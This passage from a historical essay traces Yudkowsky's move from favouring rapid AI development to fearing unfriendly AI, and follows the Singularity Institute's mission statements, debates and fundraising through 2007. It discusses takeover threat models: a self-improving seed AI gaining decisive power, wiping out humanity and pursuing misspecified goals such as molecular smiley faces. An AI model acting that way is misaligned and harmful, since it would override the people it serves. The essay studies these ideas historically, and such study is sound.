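Yudkowsky traced the end of this retreat to the period after he put *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* online in April 2002. A reader, Emil Gilliam, remarked that the AI it described looked much like a human mind. Yudkowsky replied that a "Completely Alien Mind Design" would probably be too hard for people to build because they would not understand it while building it. He later called this an excuse, comparing it to the way people who do not understand flight think a flying machine needs feathers.

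He found the way out while writing a science fiction story that he never finished. The plot involved an "Outcome Pump", a physical effect that makes a chosen outcome happen by constraining the events that lead up to it. A pump set to fill a reservoir might bring rain or burst a dam upstream, though it has no desires or knowledge. He already had two other examples of something that produces unlikely results, human intelligence and natural selection. The third example helped him see that each was an "optimization process", which squeezes the future into a narrow range of possibilities.

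AI researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, but Yudkowsky thought the word "goal" had misled him because it suggests somebody who wants something. Such a person might decide on reflection that the goal was unworthy, or not what the programmers had meant. Nobody expects that of an Outcome Pump, his hypothetical device that simply brings about whatever outcome is specified.

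Yudkowsky now pictured an AI as a machine that takes in information, uses a model to predict what each possible action would lead to, and ranks the outcomes with a utility function. With a different utility function, the same machine would steer the future toward different outcomes. When he applied this to his 1997 design, he concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for nothing, filling all the space it could reach with general-purpose tools such as "computers without programs to run". He did not explain why in detail, but the 1998 essay suggests a reason. The AI was supposed to pursue interim goals until it discovered the real one, so if there was no real goal, it would never stop preparing for one.

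Yudkowsky's accounts differ slightly on when this happened. A reader's comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) cites "late 2002" as Yudkowsky's date for the realisation, while *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (Yudkowsky and Ruby) places the "final catastrophic enlightenment" in 2003. In May 2004, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that the kind of AI he wanted would be more accurately called a "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process". That December, he mentioned his old belief in "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences as a past mistake. The change therefore came after the *Levels* draft and before May 2004, which is consistent with either date.

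Yudkowsky recalled that, as a result, he had to stop and say, "I'm not ready." But the institute was still looking for programmers in April 2003, so he had not given up on building an AI.

### Why building faster became the wrong thing to do

The new argument has three premises:

1. A mind's intelligence does not determine its goals.
2. Almost all possible goals leave out what humans value.
3. The first seed AI to improve itself far past the human level decides what happens to everyone.

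If all three are true, the first seed AI will probably destroy everything people care about unless its builders have given it the right goals. Building it sooner leaves them less time to learn how to do that.

A small calculation shows how the same person could go from wanting haste to fearing it. Let q be the chance that an AI built now would turn out well, and let h be the chance that some other catastrophe happens during a year of waiting. Suppose that a year's work raises q by an amount Δ. If every bad ending is equally bad, waiting is better when

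(1 − h)(q + Δ) > q.

In 1998 Yudkowsky thought that programmers could hardly affect the result, which makes Δ close to zero. Waiting is then the worse choice for any positive q and h, so he could say that an AI might well kill everyone and still want it built sooner.

With the new premises, q is low for a design whose builders don't understand its goals, and Δ depends on research. The less likely an AI is to go well, the less progress it takes to justify a delay. With h at 5% and q at 10%, waiting a year is worthwhile if research raises q by just over half a percentage point. With q at 90%, research has to raise it by nearly five points.

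The AI researcher Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected to this strategy in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He expected that making an AI Friendly would take longer than building the first powerful one, so a group that insisted on solving Friendliness first would probably lose the race. He also thought that anyone who worked on Friendliness without a concrete AI design would miss important things.

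Rivals increase h, the yearly chance of disaster. If h is 20% and the work takes ten years, q has to rise from 10% to about 93% to break even. Legg's objection is therefore serious if the research is slow and the rivals are close.

Yudkowsky replied that "Do the right thing" described the whole machine, so Friendliness was not a separate module to add to an AI. He also said that researchers had to forget their rivals for a while to see what the problem required. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, argued that nobody gains by being first with a plan that doesn't lead to a good outcome. He is right when q is close to zero, but his argument leaves open what a careful group should do about a careless one.

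One answer is to stop the careless group, but Yudkowsky did not yet support that. In 2008 he still thought that technology enthusiasts were more or less right about the harm government regulation does. He therefore changed his mind about AI well before he came to support banning it. The international halt that he and Soares called for in 2025 would reduce h by restraining everyone at once.

### Objections to the premises

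Yudkowsky himself had made one of the better arguments against the first premise. He wrote in 1998 that "questions of morality are questions of truth", and that truths survive increases in intelligence better than lies do. By this argument, a mind that kept revising itself would eventually drop an arbitrary goal and, having no reason for it, would never pick it up again.

Yudkowsky came to see unfriendly AI as the main danger because an AI has to judge any change to its goals by its current goals. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips would predict that pursuing beauty instead would lead to fewer paperclips, so it would keep its goal, even without a justification for it. Its goals might still change by accident, but there is no reason to expect such a change to produce human morality.

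This premise is modest, since it allows that a particular AI may be decent. A critic replying to the risk argument on Econlib readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", though he found other parts of the case too full of jargon to judge.

The second premise is more open to dispute. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that an AI could learn to recognise human happiness from facial expressions, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI might fill the universe with molecular smiley faces. In a reply that Yudkowsky quoted in *Magical Categories*, Hibbard said that a system better than people at reading expressions would "certainly not be fooled" by such pictures.

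Hibbard was probably right that the AI could tell a molecular smiley face from a happy person. But its training might still lead it to pursue the smiley face, because examples that never include molecular pictures may not distinguish between the two goals. Bostrom's point about morality applies here too, since an AI could understand what people mean without pursuing it.

A better objection is that goals are not chosen at random. Even if almost all possible goals are bad for people, programmers start from designs that people have already found useful, test them, and correct what goes wrong. Similarly, almost all arrangements of metal parts cannot fly, but most aircraft that leave the factory can. The comparison is fair as long as the programmers survive their failures, but testing gives much less protection if the first failure can prevent a second attempt, as the third premise implies.

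The second premise therefore depends on the third, which is also the most doubtful. Yudkowsky's early plans already relied on the third premise, because an AI could end the danger of nanowar only if it became more powerful than everyone else. In September 2000, Eugene Leitl, another subscriber to the Extropians list, told Yudkowsky that a self-enhancing AI would wipe out all other contestants. Yudkowsky complained that Leitl had raised many objections when Yudkowsky argued for something similar.

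Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this premise at length in 2008, and AI development since then has looked more like what Hanson expected. If power remains spread among many systems, the makers of a badly designed AI may have time to notice and correct its flaws. That weakens the case for getting everything right before starting, but it doesn't weaken the first two premises, which apply to every AI.

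Building several AIs would not by itself ensure safety. In March 2000, den Otter had suggested building three to ten at once and having them vote, like the computers in a passenger jet. Voting protects a jet when one computer develops a fault that the others don't share. It would be little use if the programmers had made the same mistake about human values in every AI.

### Who influenced him?

Voss's session on runaway AI was close to Yudkowsky's later concerns. In the topics list that the Foresight Institute published for its May 2000 gathering, Voss assumed that human-level AI would arrive within 5 to 30 years, by design or by accident, and might get its way by persuading people. He asked whether there was any way to predict or guide its goals. But his question about what "rational value system" an AI would develop was closer to Yudkowsky's old view than to his new one. The session may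 have encouraged Yudkowsky's change of view, but it did not start it, because he had proposed his Sysop Mind two months earlier.

Bostrom has a better claim to have influenced Yudkowsky, because in 1998 he had stated the first premise and concluded that programmers should give a superintelligence its values. His papers are harder to credit, because Yudkowsky had already published *Creating Friendly AI* by the time Bostrom listed machine intelligence among the new risks in 2002.

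Den Otter argued with Yudkowsky for longer than either of the other two did. In March 1999, when Yudkowsky said that people could not risk being choosy about which superintelligence they got, den Otter answered, "We _must_ be choosy." In July, den Otter called it "reckless to the point of being suicidal" to build a superintelligence and hope that it would not find a better use for people's atoms. Yudkowsky replied that he had used almost exactly those words about trying to stop the Singularity.

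So he had heard the main objections by the middle of 1999 and rejected them. One reason may be that they came with proposals he could not accept. Bostrom wanted to build in moral drives, which Yudkowsky considered hopeless, and den Otter wanted to delay the Singularity until he could become superintelligent himself, which was openly selfish. Yudkowsky also blamed his skill in debate, because he could find a flaw in any argument against him and never looked as hard for flaws in his own.

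Nothing suggests that the Atkinses asked for a safer AI. Yudkowsky only imagined what Brian Atkins would want, and he thought even that reason mattered less than his starting to work out in detail how a programmer might give a machine a morality. The person who probably did the most to get him started was den Otter, who wanted to live whether or not the universe had a purpose. Yudkowsky proposed the Sysop Mind as an answer to him, in a message asking him to reopen a discussion that had stopped months before.

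## When did the institute's public materials turn toward the danger?

In its first bulletin, in May 2004, the institute told readers how to speed up AI. It also promised not to start a project that could end in catastrophe until somebody had proved that the result would be good. By then, Yudkowsky had probably believed for at least a year that an AI with the wrong goals was the main danger. The institute's public materials took time to reflect this view, and the date of the change depends on how one defines it.

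It helps to check whether each text names AI as a danger, whether it urges people to develop AI faster, and whether it promises that the institute will build an AI. A person can consistently do all three. In March 2000, Yudkowsky thought AI might well wipe people out, wanted it as soon as possible, and was planning to build it.

| Public text | Names AI as a danger? | Urges faster AI? | Promises to build AI? |
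|---|---|---|---|
| First website, September 2000 | Unclear | Unclear | Probably |
| Notice of tax exemption, April 2001 | Only through the term "Friendly AI" | No | Yes |
| *Wired* article and Yudkowsky's reply, April 2001 | Article asks what will keep AI friendly | Not in the reply | Yes, in the reply, once there is money |
| "SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI", June 2001 | By implication | Not their purpose | Not their purpose |
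| "Why Work Toward the Singularity?", 2002 | Not in its best-known passage | Yes, for the Singularity | Not in that passage |
| "Why We Need Friendly AI", from a 2003 talk | Yes | No, it warns about faster computers | Not its purpose |
| Bulletin, May 2004 | Yes | Yes | Yes, on one condition |
| Yudkowsky's chapter on global risk, 2006 draft | Yes | Not in its opening | Not in its opening |
| Tax returns, 2000–2006 | Only through "Friendly" | No | Yes |
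| Tax returns, 2007–2009 | Only through "safe" and "Friendly" | No | Yes |
| Tax returns, 2010–2012 | Yes | No | Mainly the theory |

The first row has the weakest evidence. Timelines dates the earliest archived copy of the website to 14 September 2000 but doesn't quote it, so the row's answers rely on Yudkowsky's mailing list posts from that month. He wrote that the institute existed to build the superintelligence, and also that a superintelligence might use people for spare parts.

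A "no" in the first column is also weaker evidence than it looks. The Plan advised writers to present the hopes before the risks, so a cheerful introductory page may reflect that advice rather than what the institute believed.

### Friendly AI in the publicity of 2001

Yudkowsky started writing about Friendly AI in September 2000, two months after the founding. According to the announcement of the first draft, he meant the work to be a small offshoot of *Coding a Transhuman AI*. By April 2001 it was 740 kilobytes long, more than twice the length of the rest of that document. He had clearly found the problem harder than he expected, although he still considered nanowar the most likely disaster.

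The institute's notice of its tax exemption, from the same month, mentions Friendly AI but doesn't explain what an unfriendly AI might do. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that the institute's long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity".

On 19 April 2001, *Wired* published "Making HAL Your Pal", an article about the institute by the journalist Declan McCullagh. The title refers to the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the summary raised the question of what would keep a far more intelligent AI friendly. In a reply that McCullagh circulated as *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, Yudkowsky (2001) praised the title and summary but complained that the article had too much about his life and too little about his ideas. He wished it had included the sentence "Friendliness is not imposed, it's what the AI *wants* to do".

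The reply is more useful than the article for dating the turn, because in it Yudkowsky explained how safety fitted into the institute's work. People were angry that the institute had no code. He answered that it was begging for the money to start writing some, and "in the meantime" was doing what it could to make the Singularity safer. Theory cost little and might convince donors that the institute was worth funding. So in the spring of 2001, safety was partly something the institute worked on while it waited for the money to build.

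The institute's first short explanation for the general public, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), was published by KurzweilAI two weeks later. It defines a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, good for humans and humanity, and gives the machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator* as examples of "unFriendly" ones. Those machines are enemies of people, whereas Yudkowsky later emphasised the danger of an AI that destroys people in the course of doing something else, without being hostile to them.

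The institute published the "SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI" on 14 June 2001, a day before *Creating Friendly AI*, the treatise that explains the reasoning behind them. The 2005 Wikipedia article copied in *Yudkowsky* compares them to Foresight's guidelines on nanotechnology. Several of the recommendations concern how an AI should learn its "supergoal", the top-level goal that its other goals serve. One is that the AI should model the process that created it. If a programmer mistypes an instruction to protect people, an AI that knows only the instruction has no reason to doubt it, but an AI that understands how the instruction was produced can recognise the slip and ask.

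The Guidelines give advice on how to build a self-improving AI properly. They imply that such an AI could be dangerous, since something harmless wouldn't need safety guidelines, but they give readers no reason to think that anyone should wait to build one.

### The mission lines on the tax returns

On its Form 990s for 2000 to 2006, the institute gave its main purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". At first sight, this suggests that safety was part of the mission from the start, and Timelines lists this purpose under the founding date.

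A charity files its return after the year has ended, so the institute almost certainly wrote the line for 2000 during 2001, when *Creating Friendly AI* was either in draft or already out. The line shows that friendliness had become part of the official purpose within about a year, but not what the founders would have written in July 2000, before Yudkowsky had started on the subject.

The six-word phrase also doesn't show when the later change happened. It fits both of Yudkowsky's views, and it stayed the same for seven years, during which he went from treating Friendliness as insurance against an unlikely case to treating it as necessary for anyone's survival.

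In 2007 the institute changed the line to "To develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence". It added a second sentence saying it would support new research and help create a research community for general AI and for "Safe and Friendly" AI. "Safe" and "stable" sound more cautious, but the institute was still promising to develop general AI.

The new wording in 2007 may have reflected Goertzel's goals more than fear of AI. He became director of research that year and wanted to build a community of people working on general AI. Such a community might well bring AI sooner. The change is therefore poor evidence of a turn toward the danger, and it came three years after the policy in the bulletin.

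The institute also described itself differently elsewhere. KurzweilAI's *Singularity Institute Blog Launched* (2007) called it a research and educational institute that worked to make it more likely that everyone would benefit from the promise of AI. This description mentions neither a danger nor a plan to build anything. Someone who read only the announcement would have taken the institute for an educational charity, rather than the AI project its 2007 tax return suggested.

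A clearer change came in 2010, when the institute wanted to develop "the theory and particulars" of a safe self-improving AI, and to "improve the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances". This was the first of its mission lines to mention survival. In 2013 it emphasized making sure that smarter-than-human intelligence had a good effect, and mentioned building one only last and "as necessary". The returns confirm that the institute changed course, but they lag too far behind its other statements to be much help in dating the change.

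### A sales pitch in 2002 and a warning in 2003

"Why Work Toward the Singularity?", one of the institute's two main introductory pages, dates from its website's October 2002 redesign. A long passage that survives in *Singularity Summit 09* (2009), a post on a technology policy blog, is entirely about the benefits.

The institute argued there that people could set lower limits on what a superintelligence might achieve, but no upper limit. If people could see how more or faster humanlike intelligence would solve a problem, a smarter mind could probably solve it too. For example, advanced nanotechnology might make it possible to produce a million tons of bananas on a whim. A smarter mind could do more, and might even answer the question "So what?"

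This reasoning is sensible, but the passage applies it only to benefits, and it works equally well for harm. If a clever and determined person could see how to start an epidemic, a smarter mind could presumably do it too, perhaps by a method no human would think of.

The institute was still using the page in October 2009, when it appeared on the suggested reading list for that year's Singularity Summit. The institute added warnings to its public materials without removing the older promotion, so newcomers learned different things depending on which page they opened. In April 2004, a blogger's post, *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*, quoted the institute's website as describing a nonprofit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity".

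The warning came from "Foundations of Order", a talk Yudkowsky gave at the Foresight Institute's 2003 gathering. The Singularity Institute put an edited transcript on its website as "Why We Need Friendly AI", and summarised it in the 2004 bulletin as explaining why Moore's Law is "no friend to Friendly AI research".

Yudkowsky explained why in an e-mail in May 2003. As computers become more powerful, people who don't understand intelligence may be able to produce it by brute force. But brute force can't give it good goals, however much computing power is available, because a faster machine doesn't find the right goals any sooner. Each improvement in hardware therefore makes an unfriendly AI easier to build but leaves a Friendly one about as hard as before.

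In the Plan of 2000, a brute-force seed AI was Yudkowsky's most effective fallback if nanotechnology came first. Three years later he was warning people about this same combination of enormous computing power and little understanding. This reversal is much larger than any change in the publicity of 2001.

### Hibbard's dispute with the institute

The May 2003 e-mail replied to a list of objections that Bill Hibbard had posted the day before. Hibbard's (2003) main complaint in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* was that the institute had left out politics. *Creating Friendly AI* dismissed regulation because any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable" and because the most advanced projects would employ the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to make AI Friendly.

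Hibbard thought it dangerous to trust the good intentions of individuals, and he did not expect researchers to be in charge anyway. He thought the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by corporations and governments, and that these owners would choose the AIs' values. Corporations would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power. He wanted a public movement strong enough to force regulation on the owners, and an agency to monitor AI development.

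He also argued that the Guidelines would not constrain such owners. The Guidelines did not strictly define words like "valid", "good" and "mistaken", so a company could interpret them however it liked. The definition of friendliness required an AI to understand most human minds in detail, which he said only a superintelligence could do. Until an AI reached that level, it would have whatever values its programmers gave it.

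Within hours, Yudkowsky (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, conceded the point about definitions and agreed that the theory was incomplete and that this was alarming. But he rejected the politics because he had a different danger in mind. "There are few people who want to destroy the world on purpose," he wrote. "The problem is people doing it by accident." He argued that a company that tried to build an AI to serve its own profits would not rule the world, because it would not understand AI well enough to get what it asked for. He described people who fought over an AI's values as "fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

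Yudkowsky thought Hibbard was imagining AI as an ordinary technology, which spreads gradually, does what its users want, and has a design that a government inspector can check. If AI were like that, Yudkowsky admitted, he might dismiss the whole issue as ordinary politics. But he expected a single AI to improve itself very rapidly, and he didn't think an official could tell from its design whether it was safe.

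Yudkowsky's weakest claim was that skill and good character would go together. He found it hard to believe that anyone capable of making an AI Friendly would use that ability for something "small and mean", but he gave no evidence, and brilliant scientists have often built weapons for their governments. Hibbard's prediction about ownership has held up well, since large companies own the most capable AI systems and decide how they should behave. Yudkowsky was right that inspectors would struggle, because nobody can read a neural network's goals from its weights. But this is an objection to rules about how to build an AI safely. A ban on building one does not require anyone to understand the design, and he later came to support such a ban.

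The dispute is also good evidence that the institute still meant to build an AI. Yudkowsky wrote that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the problem well enough to have written them themselves. Two years after publishing the Guidelines, he had therefore more or less given up on making other people's projects safe with advice. He did not want governments to stop those projects either, so the remaining option was to build a Friendly AI first.

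He also described how programmers should handle a "young" Friendly AI, saying he would trust it less than its programmer and keep it from meddling in the world. He answered Hibbard's prediction that rich organisations would buy up the important ideas by saying that the institute was a nonprofit and that he was not for sale at any price. Ten days earlier, he had told SL4 that the institute needed programmers.

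The argument went on for weeks. The institute asked Hibbard to draft an enforceable regulation, and he did. On 29 May, in another post titled *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), Yudkowsky wrote that Congress was "not capable of understanding how little it knows" and was therefore dangerous. Hibbard took such remarks as contempt for ordinary people, and they reminded him of his debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. Goertzel thought the two sides disagreed mainly about how fast the Singularity would happen, which is probably the fairest explanation. If one AI will overtake everybody in a few days, there is little time for democratic oversight once it starts, but there is still time beforehand.

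### The bulletin of May 2004

In a list of frequently asked questions, the Singularity Institute said its best guess was that AI would arrive before technologies that link brains to computers. It concluded that "to accelerate the singularity, one should accelerate the development of Artificial Intelligence", and that to protect the Singularity's "integrity", one should work on Friendly AI.

The institute stated the new policy in the next item, an update on the AI project. It would not start a project with a major potential for "existential risk", meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future, until someone had "proven that the net result will be a positive one for all of humanity". It applied this to its own seed AI, and said that the theory of how to build one was close to completion but that "a great deal of work" remained on the theory of Friendliness.

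The bulletin does not present the policy as new, so the institute may have adopted it earlier. The answer about speed may be even older, since it came from the FAQ on the institute's website, and the institute had posted a list of common questions in October 2002. If so, the contradiction arose partly because the institute printed an old text beside a newer one. But someone chose to print the old answer, and nobody seems to have thought it needed changing.

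The two statements can be consistent. If unfinished Friendliness theory was the only thing delaying the institute's AI, then finishing the theory would speed up that AI as well as make it safe. But the FAQ recommends accelerating AI in general, and that could defeat the policy. Suppose the institute needs until 2012 to finish its proof, and the nearest careless rival would build an AI in 2015. The institute then has three years to build its own. If enthusiasm for AI helps the rival finish in 2011 instead, the proof comes a year too late, even if the institute keeps its promise.

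The institute was also vague about how much proof it wanted. The policy requires proof that the result will be good for everyone, but the next sentence requires only that the theory be "complete enough to allow project initiation", and the institute's appeal for Yudkowsky's salary requires it to be "sufficiently complete". Both conditions are much weaker than proof, and the institute would decide for itself when it had met them.

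The institute still wanted to build "the world's first artificial general intelligence", and this project was the "centerpiece" of its work. The project had two confirmed team members, including Yudkowsky, and was looking for more right away. In a closing description for people who knew nothing about it, the institute promised a "safe singularity" that would make diseases such as Alzheimer's and AIDS much easier to deal with.

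The policy required builders to wait until they knew enough to start. This had little practical effect in 2004, when the institute had neither the money nor the people to begin. But the policy is the earliest of these documents in which the institute puts safety ahead of speed and accepts a limit on what it may do. The Guidelines had explained how to build carefully but had not required builders to wait.

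### Which date is right?

By the end of June 2001, the institute had released a short introduction, a set of guidelines and a book-length treatise on how an AI's goals could go wrong. Writers who date the turn to 2001 are right in that sense, but the institute did not then consider AI the main danger, and it was still in a hurry.

Yudkowsky's own change of mind is best dated to 2002 and 2003. The same date applies to the institute only if his mailing-list posts count as its public position. There is some case for counting them, because he was its only researcher and signed the posts with his title. But in the autumn of 2002 the institute's website carried "Why Work Toward the Singularity?", and in the spring of 2004 it still described the institute as devoted solely to creating the Singularity.

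Short histories of the institute usually date the turn to 2005, the year it moved to California, and that date fits its public emphasis. According to Timelines, the institute gave presentations on AI and existential risk that year at Stanford and two other venues. By November, its Wikipedia article described its main donors as people who saw rogue AI as a greater threat than biological, nuclear or nanotechnological weapons. This is the earliest of the public descriptions to put AI above nanotechnology, which the founding plan had ranked first. The statement is only about donors, and supporters probably wrote the article, but the donors are unlikely to have got the idea from the founding plan.

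By then Yudkowsky was also writing a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, titled *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He dated the draft 31 August 2006. Yudkowsky (2006) began by arguing that "by far the greatest danger of Artificial Intelligence" is that people decide too early that they understand it. He was writing for readers who worried about asteroids and pandemics rather than people who already wanted a Singularity.

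The institute recognised the danger before 2005, as its warnings of 2001 and 2003 and its policy of 2004 show. The turn took about four years, but if one date has to stand for it, May 2004 is better than 2005, because the institute's promise to wait changed what it would do. The institute still promised to build an AI after the turn.

### Did the founders simply want to accelerate AI?

According to many accounts, the institute was founded to accelerate the development of AI. This is true in the sense that the founders wanted AI sooner than it would otherwise have come. The Plan's target date for AI was at least ten years earlier than its forecast based on the pace of development at the time.

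It is less accurate if it means that the founders wanted to speed up the whole field. The Plan did propose an open AI industry, but within weeks of incorporating they dropped that idea and decided that a private team would build one particular AI. An organisation that only wanted faster AI could have published its designs and helped anyone who asked.

The word "simply" wrongly implies that the founders had not thought about the danger. Yudkowsky had been writing about it for months before the founding.

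By 2011, the institute's Wikipedia article, copied in *Singularity Institute* (2011), also misstated its original purpose. It said the institute was founded in 2000 "to develop safe artificial intelligence software" and to raise awareness of AI's dangers as well as its benefits. The 2005 version had given the goal as a theory of Friendly AI and software based on that theory, with wider discussion of "moral artificial intelligence" as a secondary aim. It had not mentioned raising awareness of dangers. Someone had updated the stated purpose but still dated it to 2000.

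## How did the institute grow after 2004 and move to Silicon Valley?

Tyler Emerson had been executive director for less than three months when he sent the May 2004 bulletin. He was an organiser rather than a researcher. According to the 2005 Wikipedia article copied in *Yudkowsky*, he had worked with the futurist John Smart on the first of the yearly Accelerating Change Conferences at Stanford University. In the bulletin, the institute listed his main interests as nonprofit management, marketing, "relationship fundraising", leadership and planning. His job was to build a larger community with enough resources to develop Friendly AI.

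Emerson was much less cautious about publicity than Yudkowsky had been in the Plan. The bulletin included the businessman W. Clement Stone's advice to tell everyone what you want to do, because someone will want to help. It also included a request that readers forward it and a testimonial from the transhumanist Anders Sandberg, who called the institute's research a "bold attempt" to explore the limits of intelligence.

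The institute made three appointments between March and June 2004, only one of them for research. Emerson was to manage and raise money, and Michael Anissimov was to handle advocacy part-time. Michael Wilson became associate researcher on 1 June. He was probably the second "confirmed" AI team member that the bulletin had mentioned two weeks earlier. The new Canadian branch was also mainly for raising money.

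### The campaign against Asimov's laws

Emerson's first public campaign was about the wrong way to make an AI moral. The film *I, Robot*, due for release on 16 July 2004, took its title from Asimov's book of stories about robots that follow three laws. A robot must not harm a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two.

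The institute believed many people saw Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as a realistic way to build a moral AI. Asimov often wrote about how the laws could fail. For example, a robot that may not let anyone come to harm has a reason to stop people from climbing mountains, even if they want to. The institute planned a website called "3 Laws Unsafe" to continue this criticism and encourage "critical, technical thinking" about the laws.

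In the May bulletin, the institute called the project urgent and asked for designers, writers and people who could get the site ranked high in searches for the film. AsimovLaws.com opened on 14 July, eight weeks after the bulletin and two days before the film. The Wikipedia article describes the site as a widely discussed success, which may be a supporter's view, but it also reports that the site was linked from Slashdot, one of the first places where Yudkowsky had wanted to find readers.

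The campaign reversed his advice in the Plan, which was to present the hopes before the risks. AsimovLaws.com introduced visitors to the institute through an unsolved problem. Anyone who had seen the film could understand why simple rules might go wrong, without first having to accept nanotechnology or seed AI.

### The 2004 appeal

From July to October that year, the institute also ran a matching appeal to fund Yudkowsky's salary. The appeal had a goal of $20,000 and raised $35,000, according to *Yudkowsky*.

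That is about $11,700 a month, two and a half times the rate in March and April. The comparison somewhat overstates the appeal's effect, because people who would have given anyway had a reason to wait until someone would match their gifts. But the institute had raised 75% more than its target, and it had more than enough to pay Yudkowsky a subsistence salary for the next year.

The appeal was for Yudkowsky's work on the theory of Friendly AI. He had just released "Collective Volition", which proposed that such an AI should get its goals by studying evidence about people and trying to work out what they truly wanted, rather than from a list of values written by its programmers. What people truly wanted might differ from what they asked for. Yudkowsky later renamed the idea "coherent extrapolated volition".

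### An advisory board

On 14 October 2004, the institute announced an advisory board with two members, Nick Bostrom and Christine Peterson. Ray Kurzweil and Aubrey de Grey, a researcher on ageing who had co-founded a prize for extending the lives of mice, joined later that year.

The board gave the institute credibility that it could not yet get from its own results. Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford, and Peterson was vice president of the Foresight Institute. Kurzweil was much better known than anyone on the staff. Most of the people the institute hoped to reach had probably learned the word "Singularity" from him, although his idea of it differed from the institute's.

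The list alone does not show how much these four influenced the institute, because advisers can lend their names without doing much work. But in 2007, Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* reported that Kurzweil was joining the board of directors, which, unlike an advisory board, is legally responsible for running a charity.

### The move to California

Timelines dates the institute's move from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area to 2 February 2005. Emerson moved to Sunnyvale and Yudkowsky to neighbouring Santa Clara, both in Silicon Valley. Anissimov followed in August, when he began working full-time.

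According to the Wikipedia article, the institute moved to Silicon Valley because dozens of its donors and supporters lived in the area, which gave it a "strategic advantage". Only nine people had given money in March and April 2004, so unless the number of donors had grown quickly, most of these people must have been supporters rather than regular donors. Emerson also knew the area's futurists from his conference work at Stanford, and the Foresight Institute was in nearby Palo Alto.

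The move fit the hope, expressed in the Plan, of finding rich supporters in Silicon Valley. It had little to do with the change in Yudkowsky's view of AI. An organisation that wanted to warn governments might have moved to Washington, and one that wanted to do cheap theoretical research could have stayed in Georgia.

The main drawback of Silicon Valley was its cost. Brandon Reinhart, the prospective donor who studied the institute's tax returns, later suggested in *SIAI—An Examination* (2011) that it consider moving to "a cheaper part of the planet", because its researchers would have to accept low pay. In 2005 the institute still needed to find donors, and his advice is sensible for a group that already has them.

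### How Peter Thiel became a donor

Less than eleven months after the move, Peter Thiel, co-founder and former chief executive of PayPal, was supporting the institute. From 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006, he matched donations up to a total of $100,000. Donors gave enough to receive the full match, so the challenge should have brought in $200,000, nearly six times as much as the 2004 appeal. Thiel joined the advisory board on 13 February, six days before the challenge ended.

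It is unclear whether Thiel or the institute made the first approach. In the Plan, Yudkowsky had expected the institute to publish articles and wait for rich readers to get in touch, but Emerson's job included looking for them. Timelines lists Thiel's support among the achievements of Emerson's time as director, which fits the dates but does not show that Emerson recruited him.

Thiel's motives are not much clearer. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation* describes him as believing in "the importance and desirability of a technological singularity". If he held that view in 2005, the institute's original promise of a singularity attracted him at least as much as its newer warning about AI. But the club is a membership site for people interested in living longer, and this is a summary of his opinions, not his own statement.

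He became one of the institute's most important donors. The same page puts his foundation's total giving at more than $1,627,000, and MIRI lists the foundation among contributors who have each given at least $500,000. The Atkinses, whose money started the institute, are not on that list.

### The $400,000 challenge of 2007

In May 2007 the institute announced a matching challenge of $400,000, four times the size of Thiel's first one. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) publicised it in a short notice from a reader called "Tyler", presumably Emerson. The money was to support long-term research on "safe, stable self-improving systems", nearly the same wording as the new mission line on that year's tax return. The institute also released a ten-minute film with interviews, featuring Peterson, de Grey and the AI researcher and entrepreneur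 Barney Pell.

In the appeal, which Fight Aging! reproduced, the institute predicted that humanity would probably create a powerful AI in the coming decades. It said it existed to confront "the opportunity and the risk" and promised to use the money for research, education and outreach.

The sources disagree about Thiel's part in the matching challenge. Boing Boing's notice says only that he backed it, and Fight Aging! that he funded it. According to Live Forever Club, he put up half of the matching money, which would be $200,000, but Reinhart found only $125,000 in gifts from him in 2007. The challenge may have fallen short, since Thiel would have owed matching money only if other people gave. He may also have paid part of his share in 2008.

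The other two large gifts that year were $123,000 from Robert F. Zahra Jr and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. Together they total $198,000, almost exactly the other half of the matching money. Zahra and Cartmell may have supplied that half, which would fit the appeal's thanks to "matching fund donors" in the plural, but the similar amounts could be a coincidence.

### What the institute took in and spent

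The tax returns show only roughly how the institute's income grew. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a database page on the charity's finances, provides scanned forms for these years but extracts totals only starting in 2010, when the institute took in $914,898 and spent $644,669. For the earlier years, we can set some limits on its income from the type of form it filed and the errors that Reinhart found.

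The institute still filed the short return for 2004, so its income was below $100,000, and it ended that year with about $32,450. Its 2005 return lists $165,284 at the end of the year, but its 2006 return starts with $95,105. The $70,179 difference is close to the $72,000 in programme costs that the institute reported elsewhere on the 2005 return. Reinhart concluded that the institute had probably left most of these costs out of its total, and that no money had disappeared.

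With the missing expenses included, the institute's real surplus in 2005 was about $63,000. The return shows savings rising by $132,834 after the expenses it counted, so the institute must have taken in at least that much. Its income therefore grew by at least a third in the year it moved to California. Some of the growth may be due to Thiel, since his challenge began twelve days before the end of the year and Americans often make charitable gifts in December.

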